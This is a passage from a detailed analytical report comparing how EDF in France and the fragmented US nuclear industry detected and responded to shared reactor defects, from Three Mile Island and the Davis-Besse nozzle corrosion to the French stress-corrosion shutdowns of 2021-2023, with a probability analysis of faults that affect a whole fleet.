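Aalo has a point, since INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants. Many of the start-ups also have nothing to inspect yet, and membership looks like an extra cost to a company that has never run a reactor. But the reluctance is far from universal. INPO's supplier programme had 11 members at the time, including newcomers such as TerraPower and X-energy, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. Some of the remaining reluctance may disappear as the start-ups build plants.

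Still, the start-ups weaken the arrangement Rees described. An accident at a small new reactor could damage the whole industry, but its owner would bear only part of that loss. Many of these companies plan to own and run their reactors as well as design them, so a new plant may have no experienced utility to bring it into INPO. They also compete for investors and customers with designs they want to keep private, while the regional utilities of 1979 rarely had to compete in this way.

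The timing is awkward because the NRC increasingly depends on the industry's own efforts. It already relies on INPO for some oversight of training. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, called INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. The NRC and INPO jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) for review by other countries. Fewer inspections are easier to defend at plants that INPO visits than at plants it does not visit. Insurers may fill part of this gap in oversight, since they use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

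### What EDF changed

EDF's engineers could decide on one change for a whole series of reactors, so the company did not need an association of owners to spread the lessons of Three Mile Island. At the time of the accident in March 1979, at most six of the 58 reactors in EDF's eventual fleet were running, compared with about 70 in the United States.

Some of EDF's changes dealt directly with what had gone wrong. It replaced the relief valves on its pressurizers with pairs of valves in series, so that if the first sticks open, the second closes by itself. It also gave every plant a safety engineer, on call at all hours, who checks the state of the reactor independently in case the crew has misunderstood it, as the crew at Three Mile Island did for more than two hours.

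The deeper change was to the emergency procedures, which had required a crew to identify the accident and then follow the instructions for it. Those instructions were little help if the crew got the diagnosis wrong. EDF and Framatome developed procedures that start from the physical state of the reactor, such as how much water covers the core and how well heat is leaving it. A crew can then keep the core cool without knowing where the leak is.

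Although having one operator meant that a single decision covered the whole fleet, the technical work still took time. EDF could build new equipment into reactors still under construction, but the new procedures took more than a decade to spread through the fleet, because engineers had to develop and test them for each series and then retrain the crews.

American owners had to make their changes plant by plant, and some changes took much longer. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by POGO, a watchdog group critical of the NRC, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing from at least 62 plants. The NRC had considered some of the underlying problems resolved as early as 1978. One involved the sump, the pit that collects leaked water so that pumps can return it to the core. That problem had come up again four times since the NRC declared it resolved in the mid-1980s.

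POGO's list covers many kinds of safety problems, so it does not directly measure the response to Three Mile Island. EDF was also lucky in its timing, because it could change most of its reactors before they had run. An operator with a finished fleet would have had to make the same changes during shutdowns, at plants the country already depended on for electricity.

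## Cracked nozzles, 1991 to 2002: how each country passed on a warning

The 1990s offer a better test than Three Mile Island of whether one operator learns faster than many. Three Mile Island is a poor test because EDF had only just begun to run its fleet at the time, whereas in the 1990s both countries were running dozens of pressurized water reactors with the same weakness in their vessel heads. EDF found the first leak in 1991 and began replacing heads within about two years. The American regulator knew of the French leak within two months, but ten years later acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the vessel head of a reactor in Ohio.

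### A weld leak at Belleville

A smaller case from the same year shows how EDF dealt with a fault that several plants might share. *Advantages and Disadvantages of the French Nuclear Power System* (DiBella, 1993) describes it from fieldwork inside the company. On Saturday 22 June 1991, a worker on his rounds at the Belleville plant noticed water on the floor during a routine test before start-up. It was leaking from a nozzle weld on a safety injection system. The plant's safety staff immediately told their counterparts at the seven other sites with 1,300-megawatt reactors and the on-call team at headquarters.

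On Monday, headquarters began discussing the problem with Framatome. On Tuesday, the engineers chose a temporary fix, a collar around the pipe. They could send repair crews at once because Framatome and a second contractor had helped build the plants and already had open contracts with EDF. Meanwhile, headquarters identified more than 70 similar nozzles on other safety systems. Inspectors found the same fault at 13 of the other 17 large units. At one plant, a crew started work within two working days of the discovery.

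Standardization let engineers design one repair and use it everywhere, but it also meant that the fault affected 14 of EDF's 18 largest reactors. DiBella notes that the 13 later cases required shutdowns. The problem was also easy, since the leak was visible and the repair was simple.

### Why the nozzles crack

The fault in the vessel heads was much harder to find. The nozzles that carry the control rod shafts through the head were made of Alloy 600, a mixture of nickel, chromium and iron that resists ordinary corrosion very well. But in 1959, Henri Coriou of the CEA's laboratory found that samples under strain could crack after months in very pure hot water. The NRC's *U.S. Plant Experience With Alloy 600 Cracking and Boric Acid Corrosion* reports that other researchers could not reproduce the result and suspected that his water was contaminated. Coriou was right, and by the early 1980s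 steam generator tubes made of the alloy were cracking in working reactors.

Engineers call this stress corrosion cracking. It occurs only when a susceptible metal is under tension in hot water. In a vessel head, much of the tension comes from manufacturing. A weld on the underside of the head holds each nozzle in place. The weld shrinks as it cools, which pulls the nozzle slightly out of round and leaves the metal permanently under tension.

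A crack along the length of the nozzle lets water out, but the nozzle normally stays in place. A crack around the nozzle is more dangerous because it can cut all the way through. The pressure could then shoot the nozzle and its control rod mechanism out of the head, leaving a hole in the primary circuit.

Even a small leak can be dangerous, because the water contains boric acid. Escaping water usually turns to steam and leaves dry crystals that do little harm. But if the acid stays wet, it can corrode carbon steel at up to four inches a year. The head is carbon steel more than six inches thick, with a thin stainless steel liner inside that is not designed to hold the pressure by itself.

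### What EDF did after Bugey

French rules required a pressure test of the primary circuit every ten years. On 23 September 1991, EDF was testing the third reactor at Bugey at 207 bar, about a third above its normal operating pressure, when acoustic sensors detected a leak of about a litre an hour. It came from one of the 65 nozzles in the vessel head.

EDF had missed earlier hints. Framatome had already listed the nozzles among the parts most likely to suffer stress corrosion, but EDF had not ranked them among its most sensitive components. Schneider, Panten and colleagues reported this in *Vessel Head Penetration Cracking in Nuclear Reactors* (Greenpeace, 1993). They were campaigning against nuclear power, but took most of their figures from EDF, the French regulator and the trade press.

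EDF first checked two other reactors that were already shut down, Bugey 4 and Fessenheim 1, and found cracks in both. By March 1993 it had inspected about 700 nozzles at 18 of its 53 pressurized water reactors. Schneider and colleagues' reactor-by-reactor list adds up to 38 cracked nozzles, about 5 per cent of those inspected. Thirteen of the 18 reactors had at least one.

This response was slower than the one to Belleville. Eighteen months after the leak, EDF had inspected every nozzle at only ten reactors. Workers had to do the early inspections largely by hand, which exposed them to radiation, and inspection robots became available only during 1992. In the first months, EDF also looked mainly at nozzles without control rod mechanisms, which were easier to reach, although the leaking nozzle at Bugey had one.

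EDF's engineers also wrongly predicted few cracks in the 28 reactors of the CP1 and CP2 series, because their vessel heads ran about 25 degrees cooler than those at Bugey. In November 1992, inspectors found three cracked nozzles at one of these reactors, Blayais 1, and later found more at Tricastin and Gravelines. EDF's chief safety inspector then conceded that stress and the condition of the metal mattered much more than temperature and operating time. In December, metallurgists examining the nozzle from Bugey 3 reported the beginnings of a crack running around its outside, the more dangerous direction.

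Without waiting for a better theory, the French regulator told EDF, in principle, to prevent any crack from going all the way through a nozzle between inspections. EDF had to remove the insulation and inspect the bare head at every refuelling. It also had to test the nozzles with eddy currents, which reveal cracks that have not yet leaked. If inspectors found any sign of cracking, EDF had to test more often. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, these repeated inspections cost so much that replacing the head was cheaper.

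EDF installed its first special leak detectors on a vessel head in January 1992, at Bugey 2. They performed worse than expected, so the regulator let the reactor run for only three months, and EDF fitted a better system in May. At Bugey 4, EDF temporarily used a head made for Lemóniz, a Spanish plant that was never finished. EDF replaced six heads in 1993 and 1994, and French orders for replacement heads reached 29. By 2000, inspectors had found cracks in about 6.5 per cent of the French nozzles they had examined.

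Early estimates of the programme's cost ranged from $58 million to $75 million per plant. Schneider and colleagues calculated that EDF had lost more than 1,200 reactor-days of operation to the problem by the end of 1992, and put the cost of replacing that electricity at about 8 billion francs.

### The same news in America

The NRC started an action plan on nozzle cracking in 1991, and an internal trip report dated 15 November that year mentioned a crack around the outside of the Bugey nozzle. The warning did reach American owners in 1993, when they received a detailed account of the leak that covered the French inspections and leak detection, and were asked to review their own inspection programmes.

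But nobody required them to do much about it. Owners of reactors from the same vendor had formed groups to study shared problems, and these groups told the NRC the risk was low. In November 1993 the NRC agreed there was no immediate safety concern. It expected most cracks to run lengthwise and to leak well before a nozzle failed. It also assumed that staff walking around the plant would see boric acid deposits before the acid did serious damage.

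Some evidence supported this view. A study for the NRC in 1994 counted 101 nozzles with signs of cracking among 4,181 inspected at 67 foreign reactors, while Point Beach in Wisconsin had none after 23 years of operation. The study attributed the difference to how manufacturers had made the nozzles. But Point Beach was the only American plant in the comparison. Inspections at two other plants that year found one affected nozzle at each. At D.C. Cook in Michigan, the deepest crack went 6.8 millimetres into a wall 16 millimetres thick.

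By 1996 the industry was treating the cracking as mainly an economic problem. The NRC disagreed and wrote to all owners of pressurized water reactors in 1997, but only to ask how they planned to monitor the nozzles. It then accepted joint replies from the owners' groups without checking what each plant was doing. The group for Babcock & Wilcox reactors had assumed its members would inspect their vessel heads closely and clean off old deposits, but it could not make them.

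The NRC was also losing some of its ability to learn from events. After Three Mile Island, it had set up an office to analyse operating experience, but it abolished the office in 1999 to save effort. In 2001 it also dropped a procedure for inspecting plants' boric acid programmes because inspectors had rarely used it. Some NRC staff knew from tests how quickly wet acid could corrode steel, but the results were not widely known inside the agency.

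The reassuring assumptions began to fail in February 2001, when the owner of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found nine leaking nozzles at its third reactor. Two of them had cracks that extended 165 degrees around the nozzle, almost halfway. The leaks left only very small deposits outside, so visual inspections could easily miss them. According to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Pressure Boundary Integrity Issues*, the agency sent all owners of pressurized water reactors a bulletin about these cracks on 3 August 2001.

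### Davis-Besse, 2002

The bulletin asked owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. One of these reactors was Davis-Besse, where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March 2002. By then, all six of the other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles.

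GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the audit office of Congress, describes what happened next. In September 2001, NRC staff judged that Davis-Besse failed four of the five safety principles they were using to decide the case. The agency drafted a shutdown order but believed it needed direct proof of a leak to issue it, which it could get only by shutting the plant down for inspection. It accepted a compromise in which FirstEnergy would run the reactor slightly cooler, take some other precautions and shut it down by 16 February.

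On 5 March 2002, contractors were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped sideways. Solid steel should have held it upright, but beside it was a cavity about five inches wide and seven inches long, which went through all 6.63 inches of steel to the liner. The liner, between 0.2 and 0.3 inches thick, had bulged outward and begun to crack. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water through the hole, and the core might have melted if the emergency systems had also failed. The NRC later estimated that the head would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

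The leak had left many signs. Staff had cleaned boric acid off the air coolers in the containment building 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and rust had appeared on the radiation monitor filters. During the 2000 refuelling, they photographed rust-coloured deposits on the head itself. They could inspect and clean the head only through small openings, because FirstEnergy had put off a modification for over a decade, mainly to save money. They left some of the deposits in place so the reactor could restart on schedule. The leak from the worst nozzle was probably about 0.025 gallons a minute, far below the one gallon a minute that the NRC allowed from unidentified sources.

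The shutdown lasted two years and cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, only $47 million of it for a new head. In February 2003, the NRC ordered inspections at every American pressurized water reactor. The table compares how quickly the two countries reached each stage.

| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First leaking nozzle in a vessel head | September 1991 | Autumn 2000 |
| First inspections of the nozzles | Autumn 1991 | Spring 1994 |
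| Regulator requires inspections of the bare head | Early 1990s | February 2003 |
| First replacement heads | 1993–1994 | 2002–2003 |

### Was it the single operator?

France responded about a decade sooner, but having one operator may not be the main reason. French test methods helped, because they raised the pressure more than American rules required, and the same crack might have gone unnoticed in the United States. The difference in testing explains why France found the problem first, but not why American owners did so little after hearing about it.

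The nozzles may have differed too. American reactors had run for almost 22 years on average before anyone found a leaking nozzle, whereas the nozzle at Bugey leaked after about ten. A full American inspection in 1993 might therefore have found few cracks and seemed to confirm that the problem was limited to France. Repeated inspections would have been more useful. The NRC task force thought FirstEnergy could have found the cracking at Davis-Besse as early as 1996.

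Operators in other European countries owned only a few reactors each, but some acted on the news from Bugey within about a year. In May 1992, the Swedish company Vattenfall inspected 12 of the 65 nozzles at Ringhals 2 and found signs of cracks in four. The Swedish regulator required it to inspect the rest, and the reactor stayed shut until July. Swiss and Belgian operators also inspected reactors that year and found cracks. An operator therefore didn't need to be as large as EDF to respond quickly.

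Regulators partly determined what these operators paid for an inspection and what they risked by skipping one. FirstEnergy saved money each time it put off work on the head, as long as nobody found a leak. EDF lost that option when its regulator made inspections compulsory, and American owners lost it after the 2003 order. Many American owners bought new heads because they found that fully testing the nozzles was more expensive than replacing the head and exposed workers to more radiation. Dozens of separate companies then did much of what EDF had done.

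The regulator's willingness to use its powers therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of operators. The NRC could order plants to shut down, but it had no specific guidance on when to do so, and its bulletins and letters could only require owners to reply. The French regulator set firm requirements and issued short-term operating permits. Its decisions are hard to separate from EDF's, though, because the two worked closely together and EDF also took the problem seriously from the start.

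A single operator could probably carry out those requirements more easily. EDF's headquarters could plan inspections for the whole fleet, order vessel heads in bulk and check that each site had done the work. In the United States, an owners' group could promise the NRC that its members would inspect their vessel heads, but Davis-Besse did not inspect its head properly and nobody noticed.

EDF's size also made it harder for the regulator to be strict. Nuclear plants produced about three-quarters of France's electricity, and Schneider and colleagues doubted that any politician could shut down more than 20 reactors in winter. The French regulator let Blayais 1 restart and run for four months with three cracked nozzles and a leak detector on each. The NRC was considering shutting down a single plant, which the United States could easily have spared.

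The value of the detectors is uncertain. A study for the NRC found that one type could detect leaks as small as 0.001 gallons a minute, much smaller than the leak at Davis-Besse. Yet the NRC later told GAO that such systems could not detect the small leaks typical of cracked nozzles. No American owner installed one, although the NRC had recommended better leak detection in 1993.

### Weak points in EDF's system

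DiBella admired how quickly news travelled inside EDF. Managers moved between headquarters and the plants, so they knew whom to call. EDF's policy of not firing people made it safer to admit mistakes, and plant staff and headquarters engineers studied recurring faults together in working groups. But he also found problems caused by the same centralized system.

No one was clearly responsible for generic defects. When a shared fault stopped a reactor, EDF attributed the lost time to the fleet as a whole. Headquarters designed the repair, contractors often carried it out, and the site had to fit the work into its schedule. Site staff did not feel responsible for a fault they had not caused, and contractors complained that the staff showed little interest in helping to fix it. Headquarters sometimes arranged repairs without telling the plant, whose staff learned of the visit only when the workers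 needed security clearance.

Plant staff also tended to assume that Paris made every important decision. At one site, managers decided to shut the reactor down to replace a faulty fire detector on the primary pumps, but the control room operators thought the order had come from headquarters. DiBella worried that this assumption would reduce initiative at the plants, and that asking staff to take more responsibility would not easily change it. Spreading a repair quickly is also of little use if the repair is wrong. EDF had already applied a fix for the detectors to its 1,300-megawatt reactors, but the fault had continued, and EDF was about to set up another working group.

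DiBella also worried that EDF, with so much experience of its own, might pay less attention to other operators' experience. By his count, EDF had only about a tenth of the world's reactors. It had links with American and international operators' organisations, but he could not tell whether the information it got from them changed how its staff worked.

The nozzle case gives some support to both sides. American plants had reported leaks in other Alloy 600 parts since 1986, but EDF did not make the vessel head a priority. After the leak at Bugey, its safety inspectors warned that leaking acid could rapidly corrode the steel, as had already happened at two American plants, Turkey Point and Salem, in 1987. The French regulator took the danger seriously, while many people at the NRC and Davis-Besse still believed that hot, dry deposits were harmless.

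Alloy 600 continued to cause trouble in both countries. FirstEnergy had temporarily fitted Davis-Besse with an unused head from a cancelled plant, but that head also had the older, crack-prone welds. In 2010 inspectors found that 24 nozzles needed repairs, though this time they caught the problem before the acid had done much damage. EDF found cracks in nozzles at the bottom of the vessel at Gravelines 1 in 2011 and Cattenom 3 in 2016. At the ASN's request, EDF monitors its Alloy 600 parts under a programme it updates every year. Such a programme works best for parts that engineers already suspect, but the corrosion EDF found in 2021 was in pipes where, according to the ASN, experience abroad had given no reason to expect it.

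## The French corrosion shutdowns of 2021 to 2023: one defect, many reactors

In late 2021, EDF found stress corrosion in pipes made of a stainless steel that engineers had trusted to resist it. The company shut down about fifteen reactors, or kept them offline, to look for more cracks. In 2022 its fleet produced less electricity than in any year since 1988. No pipe broke, so the defect disrupted the electricity supply but did not cause a nuclear accident.

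### The discovery at Civaux

EDF found the cracks by accident, according to *La maintenance du parc electronucleaire d’EDF en France* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court. In October 2021, during a ten-year inspection of Civaux 1, inspectors were using ultrasound to check welds on the safety injection pipes, which carry emergency cooling water into the primary circuit. They were looking for thermal fatigue, damage caused by repeated heating and cooling. EDF (2022) told a public meeting that the inspectors found signs of damage on all four injection lines, near two welds on either side of a bend. The previous inspection, in 2011, had found nothing.

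EDF cut out the pipe sections and sent them to a laboratory. In November it shut down Civaux 2 ahead of schedule and found similar signs there. The laboratory identified stress corrosion in December, according to a timeline from the regulator, ASN (*Corrosion sous contrainte détectée sur les réacteurs de type N4*, 2022). EDF then shut down the two reactors at Chooz, the only others in the N4 series. It also found the same damage during the ten-year inspection of Penly 1, which belongs to a different series, the P'4.

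The pipes are 30 centimetres across, with walls 30 millimetres thick, and most of the cracks were only 1 to 6 millimetres deep. But the cracks were on the reactor side of the isolation valves, so closing the valves would not have stopped a leak from the primary circuit.

By the end of 2022, metallurgists had examined more than 110 welds. The most exposed reactors were the 16 newest then running, the four N4s and the twelve P'4s. But reactors in the same series were not all in the same condition: ASN reported that the 2022 examinations of Cattenom 4, a P'4, had found no stress corrosion cracks.

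### Hot water, cold water and welds

Stress corrosion requires tension, and in these pipes much of it came from their layout. During normal operation, the water in a reactor's safety injection pipes hardly moves. Where a pipe joins the primary circuit, the circuit's fast-flowing hot water drives eddies into the pipe. EDF estimated that these eddies reach 10 to 20 pipe diameters along the line, depending on its bends and junctions. If the pipe has a low stretch in the wrong place, hot water forms a layer above cooler water. The top of the pipe then expands more than the bottom, which strains the welds.

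Welding also adds stress, as it did in the vessel heads, and each pass slightly deforms the inner wall. In simulations and tests, EDF also found a zone of compressed metal inside the wall, which slowed or stopped most cracks after a few millimetres. EDF thought the cracks had probably started within the first ten years of operation and had grown by less than half a millimetre a year. If so, some of the cracks at Civaux may already have existed in 2011, when the inspectors found nothing.

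Experts still disagree about parts of this explanation. EDF's engineers thought metal hardened by welding helped cracks start, but the Cour des comptes lists hardening among the causes that EDF and the safety authorities later ruled out. Since 2024, researchers have been studying whether EDF strains the pipes by frequently changing its reactors' output to follow demand. If this contributes to the cracking, that risk comes partly from the size of the fleet.

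EDF's decision to shut down so many reactors in 2022 looks justified, even though most of the cracks were shallow. In November 2022 EDF had calculated that the pipes would hold despite every crack found so far. Then a crack at Penly 1 turned out to be more than 20 millimetres deep, most of the way through the wall. Builders had repaired that weld when the plant was new, and in March 2023 EDF told the regulator that the repair had probably increased the stress in the metal. EDF also extended its inspections to every weld on these lines that had needed repair during manufacture, and to some lines it considered safe, as ASN's *Corrosion sous contrainte* (2023) describes.

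### The cost of the shutdowns

As the winter of 2022 approached, 32 of EDF's 56 reactors were offline, some for corrosion checks and others for ordinary maintenance. Nuclear output for the year was 279 terawatt-hours, 23 per cent less than in 2021, according to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*.

EDF attributes a loss of about 90 terawatt-hours to corrosion alone. Estimates from RTE, which runs the French grid, support that figure. RTE attributed about 37 per cent of the capacity missing in 2022 to corrosion and 10 per cent to maintenance that the Covid pandemic had delayed. The Covid share averaged 2.8 gigawatts, so the corrosion share must have been about 10.4 gigawatts, or 91 terawatt-hours over the year.

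Inspections and repairs for 2022 to 2025 cost about €1.3 billion. The lost electricity cost far more, because EDF had to buy replacement power at very high prices during the European energy crisis. EDF estimated that lower nuclear output, mostly due to corrosion, reduced its 2022 earnings before interest, tax and depreciation by €29.1 billion. It put the cost of the output lost to corrosion at €34.4 billion for 2021 to 2024. The Cour des comptes thought this was too low and estimated €38.4 billion, about thirty times the cost of the inspections and repairs.

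Corrosion was only one reason for EDF's record net loss of €17.9 billion in 2022. To hold down bills, the government also made EDF sell an extra 20 terawatt-hours to other suppliers at €46.20 per megawatt-hour. According to the World Nuclear Association, EDF bought the same amount back from them at €257 or more per megawatt-hour, which implies a cost of at least €4.2 billion.

The defect would have cost much less in a year of cheap electricity. However, EDF is so large that the shutdowns themselves helped raise prices. An operator with one or two reactors would have lost its output too, but it could have bought replacement power without raising the price much.

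### A warning from 2013

ASN, the safety authority, called EDF "reactive and responsible", and in July 2022 it found the company's inspection strategy appropriate. EDF had shut down Civaux 2 and both Chooz reactors on its own initiative, whereas FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, had negotiated for more time in 2001. Having a single operator probably helped, since the company that found the cracks at Civaux could also decide what to do at Chooz and Penly.

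France was less prepared for the loss of electricity, although the regulator had warned about it nine years earlier. Enerzine reported that in April 2013 ASN's president, Pierre-Franck Chevet, said it was plausible that a generic defect would force the regulator to shut down several reactors at once. The following month, in a formal opinion for the national debate on energy, ASN (2013) asked for enough spare capacity in the power system to cope.

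Instead, the margin shrank. France closed the two Fessenheim reactors in 2020 for political reasons. EDF's reactors were available 74 per cent of the time on average between 2014 and 2024, down from 80 per cent in the previous ten years, partly because of the corrosion and partly because maintenance was taking longer.

France's dependence on its reactors had made it harder for the regulator to be strict about cracked nozzles in the 1990s, but in 2022 the regulator supported the shutdowns despite the energy crisis. During that summer's heatwave and drought, however, it let five reactors keep running under relaxed limits on the warm water they discharge, the first such decision since 2003. OPECST's *Audition de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire sur son rapport annuel pour 2022* (2023), the record of a parliamentary hearing, includes the regulator's assurance that the decision did not affect nuclear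 safety.

### What limited the damage

The other 40 reactors, 32 of 900 megawatts and eight of the P4 series, were mostly unaffected. Their pipes follow a different route, and EDF judged the reactors' exposure to be low or very low. In 2022 it examined injection pipes from four 900-megawatt reactors, including one at the closed Fessenheim plant, and found no such cracks. But another cooling line at Chinon B3, also a 900-megawatt reactor, did have a crack, which had started at a flaw in a weld.

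Having several series therefore gave France some of the benefits of a varied fleet, though EDF had not planned it that way. The vulnerable layout came in with the later designs, and EDF's rule against altering reactors already under way helped keep it out of the earlier ones. The protection was weaker when measured by capacity, because the later reactors are the largest. The 16 exposed reactors made up 29 per cent of the fleet but about 35 per cent of its capacity.

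Once EDF understood the problem, uniformity made it easier to fix. At first, engineers could confirm a crack only by cutting out the weld, so the reactor needed new pipe even if the weld had no crack. EDF then developed an ultrasound test that could measure a crack's depth in place. Between late 2022 and spring 2023, the safety authorities agreed that some less serious repairs could wait for planned shutdowns. EDF also decided to replace the exposed pipes across the P'4 series as a precaution, so it could order parts and schedule crews for many reactors at once.

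Foreign regulators made their own checks, and by 2024 ASN had seen no sign of a problem on the same scale in pressurized water reactors abroad.

### A defect from the forge

Separate reactor series give little protection when they contain parts from the same supplier. In late 2014, EDF found too much carbon in parts of the reactor vessel for its new plant, Flamanville 3. As a large piece of steel cools, carbon can collect in some areas and make them harder but more brittle, so cracks can spread more easily. Forges are supposed to remove these areas before the part is finished.

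The vessel parts came from the Creusot forge, owned by Areva NP (now Framatome). EDF asked Areva to review about 1,200 forged parts across all 58 reactors then operating. In 2015 and 2016, the review found the problem in the bottoms of 46 steam generators at 18 reactors. Creusot had made 20 of them, and a subcontractor, Japan Casting and Forging Corporation, had made the other 26. Buying from two forges had not helped, because both had failed to control the same well-known problem.

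EDF measured the steel's carbon content and checked for flaws with ultrasound, mostly during planned shutdowns. It had to extend some of them. The tests showed that the steel was still strong enough, so EDF didn't have to replace the steam generators. The regulator cleared 12 of the reactors first and eventually all 18.

The investigation also exposed misconduct at Creusot, where staff had falsified some test results and failed to report faulty parts. EDF counted 89 irregularities affecting its operating reactors and concluded that none compromised safety. The Cour des comptes found that EDF had been slow to tighten its checks on suppliers. A single operator can inspect its suppliers closely, but if it misses something, no other customer in the country is checking separately.

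### The arithmetic of a shared fault

A simple calculation shows why shared faults need so much more spare capacity. Suppose each of 56 reactors is out of action 5 per cent of the time because of unexpected faults. On average, 2.8 reactors are then offline, whether the faults are independent or shared. A quarter of the fleet is 14 reactors. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least 14 are offline at a given moment is:

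P = Σ C(56, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁵⁶⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 56, ≈ 0.0000005

That is about one in two million. If one fault affects every reactor, the chance is 5 per cent, and the whole fleet goes offline together. The table adds two cases in between, where a fault affects every reactor of one design but no others. The average number of reactors offline is 2.8 in every row.

| Reactors that share a fault | Chance of losing at least a quarter | Chance of losing at least three-quarters |
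|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00005% | practically zero |
| Those of one design, with 14 designs of four reactors each | 0.4% | practically zero |
| Those of one French series (4, 28, 8, 12 and 4 reactors) | 5.7% | 0.04% |
| All 56 | 5% | 5% |

Dividing the fleet into the actual French series makes an almost total loss very unlikely, but it does not reduce the risk of losing a quarter of the fleet, because the CPY type alone accounts for half the reactors. To reduce that risk too, France would have needed many more designs with fewer reactors each, and would have given up much of the benefit of repetition.

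If reactors failed independently, spare capacity equal to nine average reactors would be enough more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If a common fault shut down the whole fleet at once, the same reserve would leave the country 47 reactors short 5 per cent of the time.

Real fleets have both independent and shared faults. Even if shared faults cause little of the lost time, they account for most of the risk of losing many reactors at once. If only a tenth of the lost time came from a fault common to all the reactors, the chance of losing a quarter of them would be about 0.5 per cent, some 10,000 times higher than if all the faults were independent. The same reasoning applies to other systems with a common weakness, including AI models that make the same errors.

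The calculation leaves out one possible advantage of standardization because it assumes every fleet loses the same amount of time. Engineers who work on a single design may prevent more faults and repair them sooner. But even if that halved the lost time, a fault common to every reactor would still shut down the whole fleet 2.5 per cent of the time. Better engineering would therefore reduce the need for spare capacity but not remove it.

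### Corrosion since 2023

By the end of 2024, EDF had checked 55 of the 56 reactors and examined more than 1,300 welds. Output recovered to 320 terawatt-hours in 2023 and 373 in 2025. EDF now handles the cracks as part of routine maintenance and expects its prevention programme to cost €107 million in 2026 and less in each of the following two years.

Replacing the pipes did not end the problem. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in 2025 EDF found new signs of stress corrosion at Civaux 2, on pipes it had already repaired. The cracks were 2 to 3 millimetres deep, according to the Albania Energy Association's *French power prices jump as EDF looks into possible nuclear reactor defect*. The price of French electricity for the following year rose by €5.20 to €67.50 per megawatt-hour before easing. Problems at one reactor could hardly explain such a rise, so traders were probably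 worried about similar reactors.

The series with little exposure have also had some trouble. In a market notice that it updated until November 2025, EDF (2023) warned that corrosion work could extend one in six planned shutdowns at five reactors by an average of 30 days. The five included Cruas 1, a 900-megawatt reactor, and Flamanville 2, a P4.

ASNR, the current safety authority, reported in 2026 that EDF's inspections had found more than 80 significant cracks, some serious enough to cast doubt on the strength of the pipes. It considers the situation under control because EDF knows which pipes are sensitive and can test and replace them. It also wants EDF to better understand how the cracks form, and planned to rule on the company's long-term monitoring strategy during 2026.

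In September 2026, EDF extended a shutdown at Gravelines 5 by seven weeks, until 25 January 2027, after finding signs of corrosion, according to nuclear-news' *EDF Extends Reactor Outage Until January After Corrosion Signs* (2026). Gravelines 5 is one of 28 CPY reactors. If it has the same kind of cracking, EDF will have to find out whether the flaw is local, like the one at Chinon, or could also affect the other 27.

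## Running the reactors: which fleet learned faster

In the early 1990s, France seemed to have learned to run its reactors better than the United States. But by 2021, when EDF found the cracks at Civaux, American reactors had been producing about 90 per cent of their maximum output for some two decades, while the French fleet had stayed well below that.

### The early French advantage

Lester and McCabe compared how light water reactor performance improved with experience in the two countries. They concluded that American performance had suffered considerably because the industry used several types of reactor technology and had few sites with more than one reactor, which they blamed on its scattered ownership. They also concluded that French performance had benefited from highly standardized designs and shared sites.

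Operating performance here means how reliably a plant can produce electricity, not how safe it is. A plant that runs without interruption may be well maintained, or its owner may be putting off an inspection, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse.

Designs and sites matter because some kinds of knowledge travel better than others. Joskow and Rozanski had pointed out in the 1970s that a new plant improves partly because engineers correct faulty or badly installed equipment, and partly because the staff get to know that reactor's peculiarities. Engineers can use the correction for a faulty valve at every plant with the same valve, but much of what the staff know is useful only where they work. A simple equation expresses the idea:

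availability = a + b × (the reactor's own experience) + c × (experience of other reactors at the site) + d × (experience of the same design at other sites)

Experience is measured in reactor-years, the number of reactors multiplied by the years each has run. If d is zero, a common design does not help operators learn from other sites. If c is larger than d, having colleagues next door helps.

Even small values of c and d could have given France a large advantage. Each year, a French CPY reactor at a four-reactor site gains one reactor-year of its own experience, three from the other reactors at its site and 24 from CPY reactors at other sites. Callaway, one of the two SNUPPS plants that ran, gains one reactor-year of its own, none from other reactors at its site and one from Wolf Creek, the other SNUPPS plant.

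Comparing the two countries cannot separate these effects from the effect of having one operator, because EDF ran every reactor in the French fleet. EDF's managers did not think standard plants were enough. *Nuclear power at Electricite de France*, based on interviews at three plants and the Paris headquarters from 1991 onwards, describes a company concentrating on changing its organisation to improve safety and efficiency.

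### Output that nobody needed

To allow for EDF's practice of turning reactors down when demand falls, Beckjord, Golay and colleagues (1987), in *International Comparison of LWR Performance*, added back the electricity that a plant could have produced but nobody wanted:

availability = (electricity produced + electricity not produced for lack of demand) / electricity at full power all year

The comparison used availability for France and West Germany, and capacity factor for Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States, where the two measures were almost the same. Shutdowns ordered by a regulator counted against the plant.

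EDF itself compared its fleet with the American fleet in the early 2000s. Stricker (2004), then head of EDF's nuclear operations, reported the results in *An ocean apart?* The capacity factors in the table are availability multiplied by the share of available output that each fleet used.

| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | about 82% | about 90% |
| Share of available output used | about 90% | practically all |
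| Capacity factor | about 74% | about 90% |
| Average time between refuellings | 13 months | 20 months |
| Average length of a shutdown | about 55 days | 37 days |
| Output lost to unplanned problems | 2.5% | 1% |

The gap in capacity factor was therefore about 16 points. Half of it came from turning reactors down and half from reactors that could not run. Output figures from 2001 support this estimate. The American fleet had 1.56 times the French fleet's capacity and produced 1.92 times as much electricity, or 23 per cent more per megawatt of capacity.

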